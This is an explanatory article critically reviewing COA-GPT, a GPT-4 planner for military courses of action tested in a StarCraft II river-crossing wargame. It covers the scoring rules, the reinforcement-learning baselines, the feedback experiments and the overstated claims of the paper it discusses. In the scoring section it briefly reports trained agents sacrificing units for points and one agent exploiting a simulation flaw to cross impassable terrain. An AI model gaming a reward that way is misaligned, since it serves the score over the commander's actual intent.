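# COA-GPT: language models drafting military courses of action in a StarCraft II wargame

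## Military planning and the TigerClaw scenario

COA-GPT is an experimental planning assistant from the US Army Research Laboratory. It sends a description of a military mission to a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, and gets back a battle plan, or course of action (COA). Goecks and Waytowich (2024) claimed that it produces plans faster than people do, that its plans outperform agents trained by reinforcement learning on the same battle, and that it adapts a plan to a commander's written feedback. Their evidence comes from one scenario, a river crossing called Operation TigerClaw, which their laboratory had recreated in the video game StarCraft II.

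### Courses of action and the planning process

A course of action (COA) is a candidate plan for accomplishing a mission. It specifies which unit does what, where, when and why. A staff normally drafts several for the commander to compare and choose from. US Army staffs do this within the military decision-making process (MDMP), a seven-step procedure for turning an order from a higher headquarters into orders for the units below. The steps are receipt of the mission, mission analysis, COA development, COA analysis (in which the staff wargames each plan against the enemy's likely moves), COA comparison, COA approval and orders production.

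The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a reference guide for staff officers, breaks COA development down further. Planners compare the strength of the two sides and generate options. They assign units to tasks, starting with the action that directly accomplishes the mission, and then add intelligence, artillery, protection and supply. Next they set the chain of command, write a statement with a sketch map, and brief the commander. At every stage they check that the plan can be carried out with the available resources, is worth the cost or risk, solves the problem legally and ethically, differs from the other options, and is complete.

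As a rule of thumb, the guide says a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time for its own planning and leave the rest to subordinate units. COA development takes 15 to 20 percent of the headquarters' share. If an attack is 72 hours away, the headquarters has at most 24 hours to plan, including about four or five for COA development. A tool that wrote COAs instantly would save only those four or five hours. Staffs can already save time more crudely by developing only one COA, but the commander then has nothing to compare it with.

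Armies want to plan faster because opportunities in battle are brief. Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues (2021), in *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*, called the Army's manual planning slow and hoped that AI would let commanders exploit short "windows of superiority" over an enemy. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, estimated that a properly manned planning cell in a division needs about two days for the military decision-making process, and thought it unrealistic to complete the whole process every day, especially with several courses of action. Three officers of a brigade in the 101st Airborne Division, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, reported that AI tools helped their staff finish three full brigade orders in about 23 hours each. The tools extracted tasks from incoming orders and drafted documents, but the officers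 still developed the courses of action by hand at the map.

COA-GPT targets the step that those officers kept for themselves. The Army Research Laboratory is still developing the system, and in July 2026 took it to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California. The laboratory aims to cut planning "from days or hours to seconds", according to its *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026).

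### The TigerClaw map and forces

Military experts at the Captain's Career Course at Fort Benning, Georgia, wrote TigerClaw as a hypothetical operation. An armored task force must attack across the Thar Thar Wadi, a dry riverbed, destroy the enemy on the far side and seize a position, Objective Lion, so that the division's main attack can pass through to the east. Narayanan and colleagues recreated the area with StarCraft II's map editor, using the largest map available, 256 by 256 tiles. Vehicles can cross the wadi at only a few points.

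Papers differ on the number of river crossings. Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues counted two viable crossings in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024). Goecks and Waytowich gave COA-GPT a river with four bridges (Bobcat, Wolf, Bear and Lion) and described the enemy as guarding three main crossings. All four bridges lie in the western third of the map, and the objective is about 120 tiles further east, nearly half the map's width.

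StarCraft II is a science-fiction strategy game, and it has no Abrams tanks or Bradley fighting vehicles. The developers took game units with roughly suitable behavior, replaced their pictures with standard military map symbols and edited their abilities. Goecks and Waytowich list these forces:

| Unit type | Friendly force | Threat force | StarCraft II unit underneath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armor | 9 | 0 | Siege Tank (tank mode) |
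| Mechanized infantry | 3 | 12 | Hellion |
| Aviation | 2 | 1 | Banshee |
| Mortar | 1 | 0 | Marauder |
| Reconnaissance | 1 | 0 | Not listed |
| Artillery | 0 | 2 | Siege Tank (siege mode) |
| Anti-armor | 0 | 1 | Reaper |
| Infantry | 0 | 1 | Marine |
| **Total** | **16** | **17** | |

Each piece stands for roughly a platoon, according to Dabholkar and colleagues. The pieces are only partly realistic. Narayanan and colleagues took weapon ranges from open sources and speeds from the scenario's operations order, but they estimated how much damage each unit deals and survives, choosing values to keep the fight balanced. Most units also have only one weapon, while a real formation has many. A battle on this map can therefore show whether one plan does better than another under the game's rules, but not how a real tank company would fare at a wadi.

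The attacker in TigerClaw has slightly fewer units than the defender, although the Army's planning guide gives three to one as the historical minimum ratio for a deliberate attack. The units are not equal in strength, and nine of the attacker's are tanks while the defender has none. Even so, a planner who wants a real advantage has to concentrate units against one part of the defense.

The game's built-in AI moves the threat units to fixed positions at the three main crossings, where they fire on anything within range. The one threat aircraft patrols a fixed route over the same crossings and attacks what it meets. Goecks and Waytowich call this representation of the enemy "simplistic". The friendly units are even more passive because Narayanan and colleagues removed their automatic reactions. A unit left out of the plan stays in place and does not defend itself.

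### How the score works

The developers replaced StarCraft II's ordinary scoring, which counts the value of a player's units and buildings, with four rules. A friendly unit earns 10 points by crossing the river and costs 10 by retreating back over it. Destroying a threat unit earns 10 points, and losing a friendly unit costs 10. For a whole run, meaning one simulated battle from start to finish, the score is

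S = 10 × (crossings − retreats) + 10 × (kills − losses)

Suppose 12 friendly units cross, one turns back, and the friendly force destroys 14 threat units while losing 6 of its own. The score is 10 × (12 − 1) + 10 × (14 − 6) = 110 + 80 = 190. If each unit can earn its crossing points only once, a perfect battle yields 10 × 16 + 10 × 17 = 330.

The formula doesn't include Objective Lion, so the force in the example scores 190 points whether it seizes the objective or halts just beyond the bridges. A force that takes Lion but suffers heavier losses can easily score less, since 10 crossings, 12 kills and 10 losses total 120 points. Narayanan and colleagues planned to add rewards that reflect the commander's intent, but Goecks and Waytowich still give the original four rules for their 2024 tests.

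A loss also subtracts as many points as a kill adds, whatever the units involved, so trading an aviation unit for a single infantry platoon leaves the score unchanged. A unit that crosses, destroys one enemy and then dies has earned 10 points net, so a planner who cares only about the score should accept that trade every time. In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) found that trained agents would sacrifice units for a higher score, and noted that a human commander might not accept such decisions. One of their early agents exploited a flaw in the simulation to drive armor across terrain that should have been impassable.

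### The reinforcement-learning agents of 2022

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error. The agent, here a neural network, receives a description of the battle and picks an order. The training program then adjusts the network's weights to make orders that led to more points more likely. COA-GPT has no such training on TigerClaw. It uses in-context learning, which means its developers steer the language model through the prompt without changing its weights.

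The agents that Goecks and Waytowich used for comparison come from Waytowich, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration*. They trained them with an algorithm by the name of Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic (A3C). The network has two outputs. One, the actor, gives the probability of choosing each possible order *a* in a situation *s*. The other, the critic, gives an estimate V(s) of the points still to come from that situation. Once the agent has acted, the program compares the points R that actually followed with the estimate:

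A = R − V(s)

If this difference, called the advantage, is positive, the order turned out better than expected and the program raises its probability; if it is negative, the program lowers it. "Asynchronous" means that many copies of the agent fight separate battles at the same time, send their corrections to a shared network and take updated weights back from it.

Waytowich and colleagues tried two kinds of input. The vector agents received 287 numbers, including the units' types, positions and health, but no information about the terrain. The image agents also received a 256 × 256 picture of the whole battlefield, including the terrain.

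The researchers divided the map into a 3 × 3 grid to limit the possible orders, because a human player can click on any point of the map, which gives far too many choices for trial and error. An order names an action and one of the nine boxes. According to Dabholkar and colleagues, who reused the network, the friendly units form five groups (aviation, mechanized infantry, mortar, scouts and tanks), and each group in turn either does nothing or attacks toward the center of a box. On this account, all nine tank units move together. Goecks and Waytowich describe the agent as controlling each friendly unit individually, which is hard to reconcile with the groups. Either way, the agents could give new orders throughout a battle, but the orders were coarse. A box is about 85 tiles wide, and none of the four bridges lies at the center of one.

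Two of the four agents learned in the ordinary way, starting every battle from the beginning. An untrained agent gives more or less random orders and seldom gets far enough to learn what a good attack looks like. The other two, the autocurriculum agents, started near the end of one recorded human game and worked backwards. The program replayed the human's orders up to a point that was, on average, 95 percent of the way through, then handed control to the agent, which had only the last few enemies to deal with. Once the agent had fought at least 50 battles with a score similar to the human's, the program moved the average starting point back by 20 percent of the game. It repeated this until the agent could fight from the beginning. The exact starting point varied at random around the average so that the agent did not merely memorize one position. Waytowich and colleagues acknowledged that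 an agent that never reaches the fixed threshold stays stuck at that stage.

Each agent trained for over 70 million timesteps, or about 112,000 simulated battles, with 35 copies running in parallel. Goecks and colleagues ran 12,800 battles a day with 35 workers in 2021, and at that rate the training would take about nine days. Waytowich and colleagues reported average losses on both sides. The last column below applies the second half of the score formula to those averages and leaves out the points for crossings.

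| Player | Friendly losses | Threat losses | 10 × (kills − losses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.80 | 17.00 | 142.0 |
| Autocurriculum, images | 2.94 | 13.17 | 102.3 |
| Autocurriculum, vectors | 10.66 | 13.08 | 24.2 |
| Plain RL, images | 13.57 | 15.02 | 14.5 |
| Plain RL, vectors | 11.22 | 12.33 | 11.1 |

Waytowich and colleagues' best agent nearly matched the human expert in friendly losses, but it left about four of the 17 threat units alive, while the human destroyed them all, a gap of roughly 40 points. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the agent matched the expert. The curriculum made a large difference only when combined with images. With vectors alone, it added about 13 points. The researchers suspected that the terrain image helped the agent imitate the human's heavy use of aircraft, and its aviation units traveled more than five times as far as those of the plain RL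 agent with images. That plain agent killed more enemies than either autocurriculum agent but lost nearly its whole force.

RL can do better on TigerClaw than these figures. In the 2021 experiments, a plain A3C agent scored slightly above a human player after only 8,000 battles, but it had different inputs and a much finer choice of targets. Results therefore depend heavily on the setup, and they also depend on the algorithm. Dabholkar and colleagues trained the 2022 network with both A3C and a newer method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the agent's behavior. On TigerClaw, the PPO agent scored far higher after about 40 million timesteps than the A3C agent did after about 100 million. A PPO agent trained for just one million timesteps matched the A3C agent, which Dabholkar and colleagues called "poorly trained".

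## How COA-GPT drafts a plan and revises it

COA-GPT is a thin layer of software around GPT-4, a commercial language model. It assembles a prompt, sends it to the model, converts the reply into game orders and draws the plan on a map for a human to review. Goecks and Waytowich used GPT-4-Turbo when the input was text alone and GPT-4-Vision when it included a picture. COA-GPT's only sources of military knowledge are OpenAI's general training of these models and the prompt.

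Goecks and Waytowich had already tried the approach on disaster relief in *DisasterResponseGPT* (2023). Their prompt contained a plan template and notes from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). A user described the emergency, the available teams and the main problems, received three plans, picked one and asked for changes in writing. The researchers tested this on one fictional case, in which an earthquake in California sets off a landslide that blocks the road into a small city. They compared plans from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard with one plan by a human and judged them comparable, but did not simulate any of the plans.

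In their view GPT-3.5 came closest to the human, partly because it alone sent rescuers to the houses beyond the blockage. But the transcript shows that GPT-3.5 first drafted a single search covering the houses on both sides, and the user then asked for a separate operation on each side. So part of the resemblance came from the user, and the feedback experiment with COA-GPT has the same problem.

### What the model receives

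For TigerClaw, the prompt includes a mission, a description of the terrain and a list of units. The mission is to move the friendly force across the river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and finally seize Objective Lion at coordinates (200, 89). The terrain description lists only a river running north to south and four bridges, each with the coordinates of its exit.

The unit list comes straight from the game and gives the identification number, type, side and position of each unit on both sides. One entry is a friendly armor unit at (12, 203), and another is a hostile mechanized infantry unit at (99, 143). The planner therefore knows exactly where the enemy is from the start. A real staff has to work out the situation from incomplete and conflicting reports. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 recent models on that task, and the best got only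 62 percent of experts' checklist items right.

The unit list omits weapon ranges, speeds and health. GPT-4 therefore has to guess how a unit will perform from a word such as "Armor", even though the game's developers had modified the units' speed, range and damage. The prompt also leaves out the scoring rules and the fact that nearly all the hostile units will hold their positions. The missing scoring rules probably matter less, because the mission already requires the crossings and kills that earn points.

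GPT-4-Vision also received a picture of the battlefield, with unit symbols laid over a satellite image. Before any feedback, its drafts scored lower on average than those of the text-only version. The two versions ran on different models, so the comparison does not show whether the picture helped.

Goecks and Waytowich present the use of military doctrine as one of COA-GPT's main features. The doctrine in the prompt is five sentences long. These sentences list six forms of maneuver (envelopment, flank attack, frontal attack, infiltration, penetration and turning movement), four offensive tasks (movement to contact, attack, exploitation and pursuit) and three defensive tasks (area defense, mobile defense and retrograde, or movement away from the enemy). They also state that commanders use the forms of maneuver to orient on the enemy rather than the terrain, and that the offensive tasks lead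 into one another.

The passage defines none of the maneuvers and gives no guidance on when to choose one over another. It doesn't mention river crossings, although TigerClaw is one. The FEMA notes in the earlier prompt were longer and more practical, with advice such as evacuating early before a landslide. GPT-4's training data very likely included fuller accounts of Army doctrine, since many of the manuals are public, so the five sentences may have only slightly influenced its vocabulary. Goecks and Waytowich report no test without the passage, so its contribution is unknown.

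### From the prompt to the battle

The rest of the prompt sets out the task. GPT-4 is to act as a military commander's assistant and give each friendly unit one of two commands:

- `attack_move_unit(unit_id, target_x, target_y)` sends a unit to a point on the map and has it fight any hostile unit it meets on the way.
- `engage_target_unit(unit_id, target_unit_id, target_x, target_y)` sends a unit against one particular hostile unit, moving it closer first if the target is out of range.

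Goecks and Waytowich state three times in the prompt that every friendly unit needs a command. This is sensible because TigerClaw's developers removed the automatic reactions that StarCraft II units normally use to defend themselves.

The model returns the plan in JSON, a text format of labeled fields that software can read. The fields are, in order, an overview of the strategy, a name for the plan, and a list of units with their orders. In the overview, the model must explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable from other plans, which are four of the five tests in the Army's planning guide. The prompt defines "suitable" only as able to accomplish the mission objective. The *DisasterResponseGPT* prompt also required a plan to fit the user's intent and planning guidance.

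This self-assessment is weak evidence that a plan is sound. A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so it writes the case for the plan's feasibility before it writes any unit's orders. In one sample plan, "Convergent Strike", the model described the plan as "acceptable due to balanced risk" but gave no estimate of losses. The distinguishability test had no purpose in the experiment, because each query was for a single plan. COA-GPT can offer a commander several plans to choose from, but the scores don't cover that choice.

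Once the reply arrives, software translates the orders into calls to PySC2, a programming interface for StarCraft II, and the battle begins. Each unit keeps its one order until the end, even if its target dies, a bridge turns out to be well defended or the neighboring group collapses.

The single order also limits which plans the model can express. An order has no start time or condition, so an armored group cannot wait until the aircraft have dealt with the enemy artillery. It also has only one destination. In "Convergent Strike" the friendly force was to cross several bridges at once and then converge on Objective Lion. But a unit ordered to a bridge exit stops there, and if a unit is ordered to Lion, the game's pathfinding chooses its route and therefore its bridge. The orders can carry out only one of the two phases described in the overview. Exploitation and pursuit, which the doctrine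 passage lists among the offensive tasks, are hard to represent because they follow a successful attack.

Both sample orders in the template contain mistakes. One uses `move_unit`, a command missing from the permitted list. The other uses `engage_target_unit` but omits the coordinates, and it gives an aircraft the identification number of an infantry unit. A model that copied the template closely would break the rules stated just above it. GPT-4 may have ignored the mistakes. If it did not, the effect depends on the translation software, because in ordinary StarCraft II a unit on a plain move order moves past the enemy without stopping to fight.

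Goecks and Waytowich describe the plans as valid but do not report how often the model left out a unit, invented a command or used a wrong number, or what happened to plans with these errors. If they discarded those plans and asked the model again, the average scores cover only the plans they kept.

Later developers have designed systems to work around this problem. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for simulated air raids that includes a validator, a program that checks each plan against fixed rules on resources, timing and the logic of the actions. When a plan fails, the validator sends the violations back to the language model, which repairs the plan and resubmits it. The researchers added this loop because language models still make errors when a plan has to satisfy many numerical limits. The full system succeeded in 61 percent of simulated missions, compared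 with 49 percent for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the system also divides the work among several specialized agents, so the improvement can't be attributed to the validator alone.

### Two rounds of feedback

Before the battle, a human can review the draft. COA-GPT draws it on the map, with blue arrows for movements and red arrows for attacks on particular units, next to the plan's name and a short summary. The reviewer types a comment, and the model writes a new plan. COA-GPT simulates the final version only after the reviewer approves it, so the reviewer has to judge the drafts from the arrows and the summary alone.

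To test this feature, Goecks and Waytowich gave the same two instructions as feedback on every plan, in the same order, whatever the draft looked like. The first was to make sure that "both our aviation units directly engages [sic] the enemy aviation unit". In the example they show, the revised plan sends both friendly aircraft against the enemy one.

The second instruction assigned only the scout to control Bridge Bobcat, the northernmost crossing. The other units, except the aircraft, were to form two groups and advance on the two enemy artillery units using the attack-move command. The revised plan does this and keeps the aircraft on their earlier task, so the model combined the new instruction with the old one.

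The average score rose over the two rounds and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, fell. Goecks and Waytowich conclude that COA-GPT improves through human interaction and follows the commander's intent. Following the instructions and improving the plan are different achievements, however, and the wording of the instructions makes it hard to credit the model with the second. Between them, the two instructions cover all 16 friendly units:

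| Friendly units | Number | What the human dictated | What the model still had to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 2 | Attack the enemy aviation unit | Nothing |
| Reconnaissance | 1 | Control Bridge Bobcat at (75, 26) | Which command to use |
| Armor, mechanized infantry and mortar | 13 | Attack-move toward the two artillery units in two groups | Which units go in which group |

After the second round, the tactical idea is the human's. The model still has to divide 13 units into two groups, find the right identification numbers and coordinates, and write 16 correct orders. This saves effort for a commander, who can type two sentences instead of 16 orders. But a higher score after such detailed instructions is mostly evidence that the instructions were good. Goecks and Waytowich do not explain how they chose the instructions or whether they tried others.

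The narrower spread in scores is even less informative. TigerClaw has little randomness beyond small variations in weapon speed, so nearly all the variation in scores comes from differences between plans, as Goecks and Waytowich point out. Using the same instructions for every plan removes most of those differences, because the instructions settle most of the orders. Bad instructions would probably have narrowed the spread too, because all the plans would have failed in much the same way.

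A few more runs could have shown how much the model and the human each contributed. A short script could have issued the dictated orders and split the 13 units by their starting positions. If it had scored as well as the revised plans, the model's judgment would have added nothing to the final result. Putting both instructions in the first prompt would have shown whether having a draft to revise helps. Several officers could also have written their own comments on the drafts they saw. That would have been closer to what a commander does, and the comments would have been vaguer and sometimes mistaken.

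The instructions also conflict with the mission. Each unit can have only one order, and the human has assigned all 16 units to the enemy aircraft, the artillery or Bridge Bobcat. If the model follows these instructions exactly, no unit is ordered to seize Objective Lion. The score includes no points for seizing the objective, so a plan could gain points in the second round while abandoning the operation's final goal.

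A staff officer who received those instructions might well have asked the commander to clarify who was supposed to take Lion. COA-GPT's prompt doesn't encourage the model to raise such a conflict. In this respect the 2024 system is a step back from *DisasterResponseGPT*, whose prompt at least required the model to ask the user when it was unsure about basic information.

The second instruction also shows how much the human had to spell out, since it had to include the command to use and the coordinates of the bridge. The Army Research Laboratory now says that conveying intent to machines across a team of soldiers and systems is a major scientific hurdle. In the 2026 version of COA-GPT, leaders can direct the software by drawing on a shared map.

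### Adapting to a new situation

Goecks and Waytowich also claim that COA-GPT adapts to new forces and changes in terrain without retraining, and can update plans during a mission.

COA-GPT will accept any list of units and any description of bridges and write a plan for them, whereas the agents trained by reinforcement learning learned their behavior on one map with one set of forces. The experiment could not show whether COA-GPT's plans would be any good elsewhere, because every plan was for the same river and the same two forces. Goecks and Waytowich leave other terrain and forces to future work. Even a small change would have been informative, such as closing a bridge or moving the enemy artillery and asking for a new plan.

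The researchers also did not test updates during a mission. Both rounds of feedback came before the battle, and the orders were then fixed. In principle, the software could pause the game, send GPT-4 the new positions and ask for new orders. The model would have to handle situations that don't arise at the start, such as units already in contact with the enemy or a group stranded on the wrong bank. Without a pause, the battle would continue while the model was writing.

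Other researchers have since used language models to change strategy during ordinary games of StarCraft II. *Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model that advises on strategy with a behavior tree, a branching set of rules that carries out the actions. Players can talk to the system as they play. In the paper's user studies, players made better decisions and adapted their strategy more easily, and novices and people with disabilities benefited most.

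COA-GPT's two commands cannot express a condition, such as having a group fall back after heavy losses. A commander could ask for this in the feedback, but the model could not put it into the orders. By contrast, a game log in *JEV-Star* (2026) shows the software accepting one plan from a language model about a minute and a half into a game and a second six minutes later. The second plan set the army to attack once it reached a size of 44 and to retreat if it fell below 26, and the system won about five minutes after that.

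## Results against trained agents and a human player

### Five plans, fifty runs

Goecks and Waytowich compared six variants of COA-GPT: the text-only and vision versions, each before feedback, after one round of feedback and after two. For each variant, the model wrote five plans and they simulated each plan ten times, for 50 runs per variant and 300 in all. They reused the RL agents' results from the 2022 paper, for which Waytowich and colleagues had tested each trained agent in 100 runs.

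Fifty runs sound like a reasonable sample, but most of them are near-copies of one another. TigerClaw has so little randomness that ten simulations of one plan end in much the same way. A standard formula gives the number of independent runs that such a sample is worth:

n = 50 / (1 + 9ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between plans. Goecks and Waytowich give no value for it, but they attribute the variation to the plans, which implies that ρ is close to 1. At ρ = 0.9 the 50 runs give as much information as about 5.5 independent runs, and at ρ = 1 as much as exactly five. Because the uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the uncertainty in COA-GPT's averages is roughly three times what it would be with 50 independent runs.

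The charts show standard deviations, but Goecks and Waytowich report no confidence intervals, significance tests or scores for individual plans. If a COA-GPT plan were equally likely to score above or below an RL agent's average, all five plans would still score above it one time in 32, so five plans are weak support for a ranking of eleven players. The RL figures are similarly limited. Waytowich and colleagues published one set of average losses for each type of agent and did not report training any type a second time to see whether the result held.

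### Scores against the RL agents

The average scores appear only in a chart. In the text, Goecks and Waytowich describe the ranking and give one number, the gap between their best variant and the human player.

Without any feedback, text-only COA-GPT scored higher on average than all four RL agents, including the previous best, the image-based autocurriculum agent. The vision version started lower. Goecks and Waytowich call its first drafts "equivalent" to the earlier agents, which is vague because those agents differed a good deal from one another. After one round of feedback, the vision version also outscored all four.

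The text-only result before feedback is the most interesting one in the paper, even though it averages only five plans. No human had yet dictated any part of the plan, and GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, had never played TigerClaw, while the RL agents had each fought about 112,000 battles on the map.

### Losses, kills and crossings

All six variants of COA-GPT, including those given feedback, lost more friendly units than the other players. They destroyed about as many threat units as the RL agents did.

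Goecks and Waytowich suggest that the losses come from the "lower control resolution" of their system, which gives each unit a single order, while the other players could withdraw a unit that was in danger. This is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation, because being able to change orders helps only a player that has learned when to do it. Three of the four RL agents also gave orders throughout, and they still lost between 10.7 and 13.6 of their 16 units on average.

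A player that loses more units and kills no more than its rivals, yet scores higher, must be earning points somewhere else. The TigerClaw score has only one other source, which is crossing the river. The image-based autocurriculum agent makes the clearest comparison, because its average losses and kills were worth 102.3 points. To beat it, COA-GPT needed this many more crossings (after subtracting retreats):

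extra crossings > 10.23 − (kills − losses)

The next table works this out for several possible results. The kills and losses are assumed values.

| COA-GPT kills | COA-GPT losses | Points from kills minus losses | Extra crossings needed to beat the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 6 | 70 | More than 3.2 |
| 13 | 10 | 30 | More than 7.2 |
| 13 | 14 | −10 | More than 11.2 |
| 15 | 14 | 10 | More than 9.2 |
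| 17 | 14 | 30 | More than 7.2 |

The lower rows are probably more accurate. If COA-GPT really lost more units than every other player, it averaged more than 13.57 losses, the figure for the plain RL agent with images. It would then need at least seven more crossings than the autocurriculum agent, even if it destroyed the entire threat force.

All this is inference, since neither paper reports how many units crossed, but it fits the way the two players worked. The mission in COA-GPT's prompt is to move the force to the east side of the river, and a unit that crosses and then dies leaves the score unchanged, because the 10 points for the crossing cancel the 10 for the loss. The autocurriculum agent could aim only at the centers of nine large boxes. Three of those centers lie west of the river and six lie east of it, so a single order could send a whole group back across and lose 10 points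 per unit. Its tanks traveled almost four times as far as the human player's, which is consistent with a lot of going back and forth.

Another possible explanation is that Goecks and Waytowich took their RL scores from training curves, which may understate what the autocurriculum agents could achieve in a full battle. Waytowich and colleagues published their agents' scores only as these curves. During training, the autocurriculum agents often took over partway through a recorded human game, so they could not earn points for what the human had already done, including crossings. Goecks and Waytowich do not give the source of their RL scores, and they may equally have used unpublished scores from the 100 test runs, since both worked on the 2022 paper.

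COA-GPT destroyed about as many enemy units as the image-based autocurriculum agent but lost many more of its own. A commander would probably look at those two measures first, so COA-GPT's higher score doesn't establish that it fought better.

### How fair the comparison was

Some conditions favored the RL agents, which could respond to the battle as it developed and had learned in training which actions scored well. COA-GPT planned once, from the starting positions, without knowing the scoring rules.

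Other conditions favored COA-GPT, and they matter a great deal because the map's main feature is a river with a few narrow crossings. The model could send each unit to any point on a grid of 256 by 256 tiles or against a particular enemy, while the RL agents could choose from only nine destinations. The prompt also gave the model the exact coordinates of the four bridge exits, which should have made it easier to get units across. The RL agents had to find the exits by trial and error, and the vector agents did so without a picture of the terrain.

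It is also unclear how strong the 2022 agents were by RL standards. Goecks and Waytowich call them the "best-performing published approaches for this scenario", but a 2021 agent from their own laboratory could aim at 64 positions along each axis instead of three. Goecks and colleagues compared 100 runs of that agent with ten games by a human player, and the agent scored slightly higher and lost fewer units. The two studies differ too much in setup to rank their agents against each other or to show whether the coarse grid held the 2022 agents back. A language model's lead over these four agents is therefore weak evidence about RL in general.

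The most useful missing comparison is with a trivial plan, such as ordering all 16 units to attack-move to Objective Lion. That order takes one line of code and would send the whole force across the river. If river crossings explain COA-GPT's lead, a trivial plan might also have beaten the RL agents, and the lead would be due largely to the scoring rules. The 2021 study included a player that gave random orders and, in a second simulator, a commander that military experts built from doctrinal rules. Either would have made the 2024 scores easier to interpret.

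### The human expert

Goecks and Waytowich added a human player in the March 2024 revision. They call this player an expert but don't say in what. The player completed the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard, using only the two commands available to COA-GPT, attack-move and direct engagement, but could give new orders at any time.

The best COA-GPT variant scored 3.4 percent below the expert on average. The expert also lost the fewest units of any player and destroyed the most, but the expert's scores varied more from game to game than COA-GPT's.

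The maximum score is 330, so the 3.4 percent gap is at most about 11 points, or roughly one unit. With 15 variable games on one side and five plans on the other, the gap could easily be chance. Goecks and Waytowich also compared the expert with the best-scoring of their six variants, and picking the highest of several uncertain averages tends to overstate how good the winner is.

The casualties tell a different story. In the 2022 figures, the human lost an average of 2.8 units and destroyed all 17 enemies, which is worth 142 points before crossings. An average of 2.8 cannot come from a single game, so those figures may well describe the same 15 games, although neither paper confirms it. If they do, the scores imply something odd about how the expert played:

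- COA-GPT lost more than 13.57 units, so its kills and losses were worth at most 34 points. With all 160 crossing points, its score could not exceed about 194.
- The expert scored 3.4 percent more than that, so at most about 201.
- Of those points, 142 came from kills and losses, which leaves no more than 59 for crossings.

On these assumptions, fewer than six of the expert's 16 units ended up across the river. The distances in the 2022 paper support this. The human's nine tanks traveled 597 units of distance, or about 66 each if the figure is a total for the group. Goecks and Waytowich give the starting position of one friendly tank as an example, and it was about 70 tiles from the nearest bridge exit. So the expert may have destroyed the whole threat force with a few fast units while much of the armor stayed on the near bank. A commander would be delighted with that result, but it scores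 almost the same as a battle in which the attacker loses most of its force.

It is also doubtful that the revised conclusion's phrase "closely matching expert humans" describes planning, because the expert controlled the units live and never wrote a plan. A direct test would have asked several officers to write one order per unit, fixed those orders and scored the result in the same way. That would have removed the expert's large advantage of live control, and COA-GPT might have done better against these officers than it did against the player. The best variant also relied on human input. Scores rose with each feedback round, so it had presumably received both human instructions, which together determined most of the orders.

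### What the March revision changed

Goecks and Waytowich posted the first version of the paper on 1 February 2024 and the revision on 28 March, about a month before presenting it at a NATO symposium in Koblenz. Readers who cite the paper as showing that COA-GPT beat "all baselines" are repeating a sentence from the February version that they had good reason to correct.

| Part of the paper | February 2024 | March 2024 |
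|---|---|---|
| Opponents named in the abstract | RL agents | An expert human and RL agents |
| Text-only score before feedback | Better than "all baselines" | Better than "all AI baselines" |
| Conclusion | Outperforms other methods | Closely matches expert humans and outperforms other AI methods |
| Reason the scores vary | Not discussed | Differences between plans, because the game is mostly deterministic |
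| Caption of the score chart | COA-GPT with feedback is "outperforming all baselines" | Unchanged |
| List of contributions | Outperforms existing baselines in speed and alignment with military goals | Unchanged |

The revision is the better paper. Goecks and Waytowich printed the full prompt, added a section on future work and cut some of the grander language, including a sentence that called COA-GPT a "paradigm shift". They also changed "military doctrine" to "military doctrine excerpts", which is more accurate for a passage of five sentences.

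The revision narrowed the claim about the baselines in the results text and the conclusion, but not in the chart's caption or the list of contributions. It lists the human expert as a baseline, and the expert outscored every variant of COA-GPT, so the caption is now false. The list of contributions also credits COA-GPT with better "alignment with military strategic goals", as it did before the human player was added, but none of the three measurements (score, friendly losses and threat losses) records whether the force took its objective.

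### The speed claim

The best-known claim about COA-GPT, that it is fast, is also the least supported by measurement. Goecks and Waytowich write that they evaluated the time needed to generate plans "across all baselines", but they give no exact figure for COA-GPT, only "seconds", or a few minutes with a commander's comments. They report how long the autocurriculum agent trained, and they report no time for the human expert.

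The time GPT-4 takes to generate text isn't directly comparable to the time an RL agent takes to train, because training happens only once. A trained agent then picks each order with a single pass through a fairly small neural network, which should take less time than GPT-4 needs to write out 16 orders. GPT-4 also needed training, on a far larger scale, but OpenAI had already done it, and Goecks and Waytowich leave it out of the comparison.

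An army cannot know in advance where it will fight, so the days needed to retrain an RL agent for a new map count as part of its planning time. COA-GPT avoids this delay, but that helps only if its plans are also good on the new map, which Goecks and Waytowich did not test.

Goecks and Waytowich did not time human planners for their comparison. They only describe developing courses of action as traditionally "time-consuming." The expert in the revision played 15 games in real time, which does not show how long a person needs to write a plan. The Army Research Laboratory's July 2026 statement about cutting planning from days or hours to seconds also came without timings.

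GPT-4 can write 16 orders faster than a staff can, but the two may not be doing the same job. COA-GPT started from a complete picture of the battlefield, while a staff's planning time includes assembling one. A fair trial would give both sides the same inputs, time how long each takes to finish a plan, and compare the plans. The US Air Force has since run a closer test, in which human planners took about 19 minutes and AI tools were up to 90 percent faster, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

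## Whether the result carries over to real military planning

### What the game leaves out

TigerClaw leaves out several of the hardest parts of military planning. COA-GPT received the true position of every enemy unit, so the task never required judging whether a report was accurate. StarCraft II units need no fuel or ammunition, and the 16 friendly units include no supply or engineer units. Neither the unit list nor the score includes civilians.

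The scripted enemy is probably the most serious simplification. A plan that beats defenders who hold their positions may fail against a commander who sees tanks massing at one bridge and moves reserves there. Goecks and Waytowich hope to replace the enemy's fixed patrols and positions with simulations of an enemy commander's intentions and strategies.

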